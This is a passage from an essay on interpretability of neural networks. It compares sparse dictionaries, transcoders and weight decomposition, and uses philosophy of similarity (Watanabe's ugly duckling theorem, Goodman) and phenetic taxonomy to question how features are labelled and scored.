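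End-to-end training removes the reward for describing anything that doesn't affect the output. But it doesn't resolve the coloured-shapes example, because both dictionaries leave the output unchanged and the sparsity rule again determines which one is learned. In GPT-2, Lee and Heimersheim found that end-to-end features affected the output no more strongly than ordinary SAE features.

Attribution graphs connect the features of different layers, usually those of transcoders. To find how much one feature contributes to a later one, the researcher multiplies its activity by how well the direction it writes to matches the direction the later feature reads from:

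```
"French":    5 × 0.4    =  2.0
"question": 12 × −0.05  = −0.6
total input to the later feature:  1.4
```

Researchers at Anthropic used graphs like this in 2025 to study how a model planned its rhyme with "rabbit". They can use a graph to predict the effect of suppressing a feature, then test the prediction on the network. The simple addition works only because the researchers hold the attention pattern fixed for each prompt and treat whatever the transcoders fail to rebuild as an extra input. These graphs therefore don't explain why the network attended to one word rather than another.

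### Decomposing the weights

A transcoder is still a substitute for the layer, and it may reach the same result by different steps. Researchers at Apollo Research therefore began to divide up the network's own weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have since applied the approach at Goodfire, an interpretability company, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

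```
W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …
```

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Removing the unneeded pieces, in any combination and even partially, should not change the output. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, because training searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

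A layer that responds to squares of any colour with a weight of 1 illustrates why that search matters. Suppose a decomposition splits this weight into pieces for "blue square" and "red square", each with a weight of 1. The pieces have to add up to the original, so a third piece must supply −1:

```
whole layer:                          1 + 1 − 1 = 1
blue square, both others removed:     1
blue square, "red square" put back:   1 + 1 = 2
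blue square, the −1 piece put back:   1 − 1 = 0
```

A test that only removes both unneeded pieces together would accept the split, because the answer is still right. Testing the other combinations reveals the error, so the method should resist the feature splitting that is a problem in dictionaries. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than in transcoders and a better balance between sparsity and accuracy, with pieces that are about as easy to interpret.

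The same procedure works on attention layers. The pieces often spread over several heads, and two of them together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also tested their understanding of the pieces by hand-editing the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended. Few dictionary results offer such direct evidence that an explanation describes the network's own computation, though this was one edit in a very small model.

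The approach answers the objection that sparse features may have no counterpart in the network's machinery, because it takes its pieces from that machinery. But it assumes that the network is modular, using different parts of its weights for different inputs. It also depends on the training text. If every training example needs two operations together, removing pieces gives no reason to separate the operations one way rather than another. Bushnaq and colleagues describe pieces with all the desired properties as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

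## How far do human categories decide which features count?

Researchers often choose which feature to intervene on by its label, which describes what a person or a language model thinks the feature's examples have in common. Any set of examples has countless things in common, so a label may reveal more about whoever wrote it than about the network. Pheneticists faced a purer form of this problem because they wanted to group organisms by overall similarity without deciding beforehand which similarities mattered.

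### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that all pairs of different objects are equally similar if every possible description counts equally. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that the duckling in Andersen's story is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Three birds are enough to show it. Swan A is white and asleep, swan B is white and awake, and the duckling is grey and awake. A predicate is anything that is either true or false of each bird. If predicates that pick out the same birds count as one, there are only 2³ = 8 of them:

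| True of | Example |
|---|---|
| No bird | Both asleep and awake |
| A | Asleep |
| B | White and awake |
| Duckling | Grey |
| A and B | White |
| B and duckling | Awake |
| A and duckling | Either white and asleep, or neither |
| All three | A bird |

Any two of the birds share two predicates, one that is true of that pair alone and one that is true of all three. Each bird in the pair also satisfies two predicates that the other doesn't. So if similarity is the share of a pair's predicates that both birds satisfy, it is 2/(2 + 2 + 2), or one third, for every pair. More birds make no difference:

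```
with n birds:
true of both birds in a pair:    2^(n−2)
true of one of them only:        2^(n−2) for each bird
similarity:                      1/3
```

Most discussions of the argument concern an infinite number of predicates, which makes infinity look like the culprit. But the finite case is just as bad, as Blumson points out in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*

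It is hard to justify calling "white" a real property of birds while denying that "both white and asleep, or neither" is one. If we call birds with the second property "matched", then a white bird is one that is both matched and asleep, or neither. Someone who grew up with "matched" as a basic word would find "white" contrived.

Some philosophers therefore accept fewer properties. David Armstrong allowed combinations such as "red and square" but no negative or either-or properties. Blumson argues that this leaves each thing with at most one property, so no two things resemble each other. He proposes keeping all the properties and giving more weight to the natural or important ones.

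### Similar in what respect?

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, doubted that importance could settle which features count, because it changes with the person and the occasion. At an airport, a spectator may group bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them. A thirsty person should group a glass of clear water with a glass of water dyed red, not with a glass of hydrochloric acid, even though the acid looks more like the clear water.

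W. V. Quine was more hopeful. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes our sense of similarity as inborn and probably shaped by natural selection, since it helps us predict things. As science develops, people replace it with standards that come from theory. Cladists did this when they began counting only shared derived characters instead of every resemblance.

*Similarity* (2010), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, makes the same point about salience with an odd example. The square of the number of electrons in an object is a fact about the object, yet nobody judges similarity by it. One reader suggested defining similarity without an observer, so that two things are similar with respect to a third if the third interacts with both in the same way.

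That suggestion suits neural networks well because the rest of the network can serve as the "third thing". Two activations are then similar to the extent that they affect later layers in similar ways. This gives a measure of importance that doesn't depend on our interests, but a standard SAE doesn't use it. Its squared error weights all 2,304 entries of a Gemma-2-2B activation equally, regardless of how later layers use them.

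### Equal weighting and the choice of characters

Pheneticists also weighted all features equally, and some philosophers of biology think the duckling argument refutes this approach. Blumson quotes James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who called classification by overall similarity "hopeless" because a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee would all be equally alike.

That is too quick, because the pheneticists never proposed to count every predicate. They excluded characters that were logically redundant, and "matched" is redundant once a table contains "white" and "awake". The difficulty is that any two of these three characters make the remaining one redundant. The choice of which two to keep decides the result, even though each has a weight of one:

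| Characters in the table | Matches, A and B | Matches, B and duckling | Matches, A and duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, awake | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| White, matched | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Awake, matched | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting one character into several gives it more weight, as when a single skull is measured in ten ways. After choosing the characters, biologists still have to decide how similar the members of a group must be. According to *Similarity*, bacteriologists tended to use a threshold of 70%, while other biologists used 90%, 95% or 99%.

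The pheneticists' best reply, as Sterner describes it, was that taxonomists only sample traits contained in the genome, so the quirks of any one choice should average out as they add more. A mutation could turn a bird's feathers white, but it is hard to imagine one that makes birds "matched". That is a good reason to prefer "white", but it comes from genetics, not from the table. The reply became stronger once biologists could read DNA, since nobody picks out individual bases by taste. For traits such as beaks and wings, however, anatomists sample what they notice, and adding more traits of the same kind would not correct for that.

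Cain and Harrison's slightly different rule allowed any characters that were not correlated by necessity, but applying it takes the same knowledge of growth as the skull measurements did.

### Where people's categories enter dictionary work

Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for during training, but people's categories still come in before and after it. People choose the training text, and as the refusal example showed, a dictionary trained on text without chats can lack a feature for refusing.

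After training, the person or model labelling a feature usually sees only the examples that activate it most strongly. These examples can seem to share a single concept when they don't. Goodman imagined three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two of them share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, a reader who compares a feature's examples two at a time could find a resemblance in every pair and wrongly conclude that one concept covers them all.

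The labels then come from a language model that learned its categories from human writing. Heap and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They also describe a method that generates several explanations for each neuron, each from a different set of the examples that activate it most strongly, and trains a smaller model on the explanations that score best. This probably makes the labels more accurate, but it also teaches the labelling model to favour descriptions that another language model can easily apply.

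Benchmarks add more human concepts, such as the professions and countries in SAEBench's tests. Chanin defines the quality of an SAE as how well its directions line up with "semantically meaningful features". This definition is reasonable for many purposes, but it gives a dictionary no credit for correctly finding a variable with no human meaning.

Chanin allows that one concept may correspond to several features, as with capital and lowercase "L", so the synthetic tests include targets such as "features 17 and 1,098 are both active". Such targets cover concepts that people would have to assemble from several features, but not features that match no concept people have.

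These choices can also reinforce one another. Chanin describes how researchers adopt whichever type of SAE wins a comparison and base the next type on it. If a benchmark rewards features for professions, the dictionaries kept after several rounds of comparison will be good at finding those features. Goodman made a related point about laboratory measurements of how similar two colours or pitches are, which he thought "create rather than reflect" a standard.

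Researchers also often choose the clearest features to publish. As a result, the published features can match human categories more closely than the full dictionary does, even if every step was done carefully.

### What readability scores measure

Researchers can calculate an auto-interpretation score in several ways. Heap and colleagues mostly used the marked-token test, called fuzzing, because it takes less compute than predicting a feature's activity token by token, and earlier work had found that the two scores correlated. In another test, detection, the language model only has to identify which passages contain an activating token.

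A low score can show that a label is wrong, or that a feature responds to unrelated things. But a high score depends on which inactive examples the test includes. For example, a feature might respond only to the word "small" but be labeled "adjectives of size". If the test contains 50 passages with "small" and 50 random ones, four of which contain "large" or "tiny", someone who applies the label perfectly will classify 96 of the 100 passages correctly. If the other 50 passages all contained a different adjective of size, that person would classify only 50 correctly.

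Harder examples fix that problem only for alternatives the tester thinks of. Goodman's best-known case is the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date and found to be green, and to other things if they are blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. The abstract of *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of the same kind of relativity. Likewise, "French" and "French or Basque" would score equally well as labels for a feature if the test text contains no Basque. A labeller will write "French" because it is the simpler idea to us, and may well be right, but the score doesn't support that choice.

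The score also doesn't depend on what happens after the layer. In the network that adds x and y, a feature for "x is between 1 and 2" would get a perfect score even though no later step uses it. Random networks can get high scores for the same reason.

The opposite error receives less attention. Let a network have a variable that is on when a text is French or a question, but not both. Its examples would include English questions and French statements, and a labeller might settle for "questions". On a test with equal numbers of English and French questions and statements, the result would be:

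| Text | Variable | Label "questions" predicts | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question | On | On | Yes |
| English statement | Off | Off | Yes |
| French question | Off | On | No |
| French statement | On | Off | No |

The variable therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing, even though it is definite. A patient labeller could find a correct description of it, but a variable that combined ten conditions might not have a correct description short enough to be useful.

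Average scores can hide important variables that nobody can name. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each dictionary, but each dictionary for their largest model had 262,144 features (64 for each of 4,096 dimensions). If 1% of those features were such variables, a sample of 100 would contain none of them 37% of the time. If it contained one or two, the average would hardly change.

Narrow features may also score higher. Heap and colleagues found higher scores in larger models, whose dictionaries were also larger, and suggested that more specific features are easier to classify. If so, splitting a "French" feature into one for French recipes and one for French contracts could raise the average score, even if the network uses only a general variable for French.

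### What dictionaries leave out

Labels cover only what a dictionary rebuilds, and every dictionary misses something. One common measure makes the loss look small. It compares the harm from using the rebuilt activation with the harm from replacing the activation with zeros:

```
prediction loss with the original activation:   2.5
with the rebuilt activation:                    2.65
with zeros:                                     10

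share of the damage avoided = 1 − (0.15 / 7.5) = 98%
```

These numbers are only an illustration, but zeros are such a bad replacement that almost any other replacement looks good by comparison. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers used a more demanding comparison. When they ran GPT-4 on the output of their dictionary of 16 million features, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

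Interpretability researchers sometimes call the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct dark matter. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs Smith and Max Tegmark found in 2024 that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error. They also found that larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. So the error is at least partly systematic, and making dictionaries larger doesn't simply remove it.

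The evidence doesn't establish that a dictionary's reconstruction error contains the network's alien concepts. If a dictionary returned every activation at exactly 90% of its size, a linear function could predict the error perfectly, and no concept would be missing. The error could also contain ordinary features that are too rare for the dictionary to learn, or pieces of curves that it approximates badly.

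Features that nobody can label are just as ambiguous. In Heap and colleagues' random-vector control, the features' labels did no better than chance, so an unreadable feature can be junk. But it can also have a function. Sun and colleagues studied dense features, which many researchers had dismissed as failures of training. They found that some tracked how far a token was from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and that others affected the model's confidence in its next word. Few people would think of either function while reading a list of example sentences, because neither is what the sentences are about.

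### Chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn

The best evidence that a network can have useful concepts people lack comes from chess. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They compared its activations along the moves it preferred with those along worse moves it had considered, and looked for sparse directions that separated the two. They did not use an SAE.

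They then kept only the directions that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new if AlphaZero's own games captured it better than human games did. It counted as teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on positions that illustrated the concept, played similar positions better.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. The sample was small, and ordinary practice may explain some of the improvement. Choosing better moves also doesn't prove that a player has grasped the same concept as the network. But the players were already among the best in the world, so the concepts are unlikely to be just familiar ideas that nobody had labeled.

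The results suggest that a network can represent concepts we don't yet have words for, and that people can understand such concepts. They don't show how many concepts are beyond us, because the researchers discarded the ones that the weaker program couldn't learn. Chess also has an unusually clear standard of success, so researchers can test whether someone has learned a concept by counting correct moves. They couldn't use that test for an unfamiliar concept in a language model.

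### Testing features without names

Some tests need no labels. For example, the experiments on mixtures of directions measured how GPT-2 and Gemma responded to pushes, regardless of what any direction meant. Heap and colleagues measured token entropy, which also needs no labels but can't show whether the network uses a feature.

A stricter test would use features known only by number to predict what the network does on new inputs. The coloured shapes show how this could work. A researcher records one of the network's outputs for three of the four objects and predicts it for the red circle:

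```
blue square:  3
red square:   5
blue circle:  0

if colour and shape contribute separately:
red circle = 5 + 0 − 3 = 2
```

With the dictionary of separate features, the researcher can predict the output for the red circle without knowing that one of the features means "red", because both features active on it have appeared before, each with a different partner. With the composed dictionary, the researcher can't predict the effect of the red-circle feature from the outputs for the other three objects, because it was never active on them. If the network's output is 2, the researcher has used the separate features to predict an output that the composed ones could not predict. If it is 9, the network treats the red circle as a special case, or at least doesn't simply add the effects of colour and shape.

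A researcher could also choose such test cases by number, looking for features that have each been active but never together. The researcher should then compare the predictions with those made from the same number of neurons or random directions, because a flexible enough rule can predict many outputs from almost any description of an activation.

Even this test requires people to choose which inputs to hold back and which outputs to predict. A network's effect on the next word is easier to measure than its effect on a conversation an hour later. But these choices concern what the network does and don't determine how its activity should be divided into features.

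### The case for readable features

Many people who build dictionaries would reply that readability was meant to be useful as well as to serve as evidence. An auditor who learns only that feature 48,112 caused a model's answer can't do much with that, even if it is true. A description that is slightly wrong but understandable may be more useful, much as bacteriologists can identify a culture without knowing its descent. Goodman conceded that statements of similarity remain "serviceable in the streets", where the context makes clear which similarities matter.

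It is reasonable to choose readable features for a particular job. The case for doing so is weaker when someone uses those features to claim that a model is safe, because the danger might lie in the part of the model that has no labels.

An auditor can pursue both aims, however, by working with the readable features and separately measuring how much the network depends on everything else. The auditor could remove all the unlabelled features, along with the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to rebuild, and see which behaviours change. Removing random parts of the activation of the same size would show how much of the change comes from the damage alone. If the model still refused the same requests but became much worse at arithmetic, the labelled features would be a plausible basis for studying refusals but a poor one for studying arithmetic.
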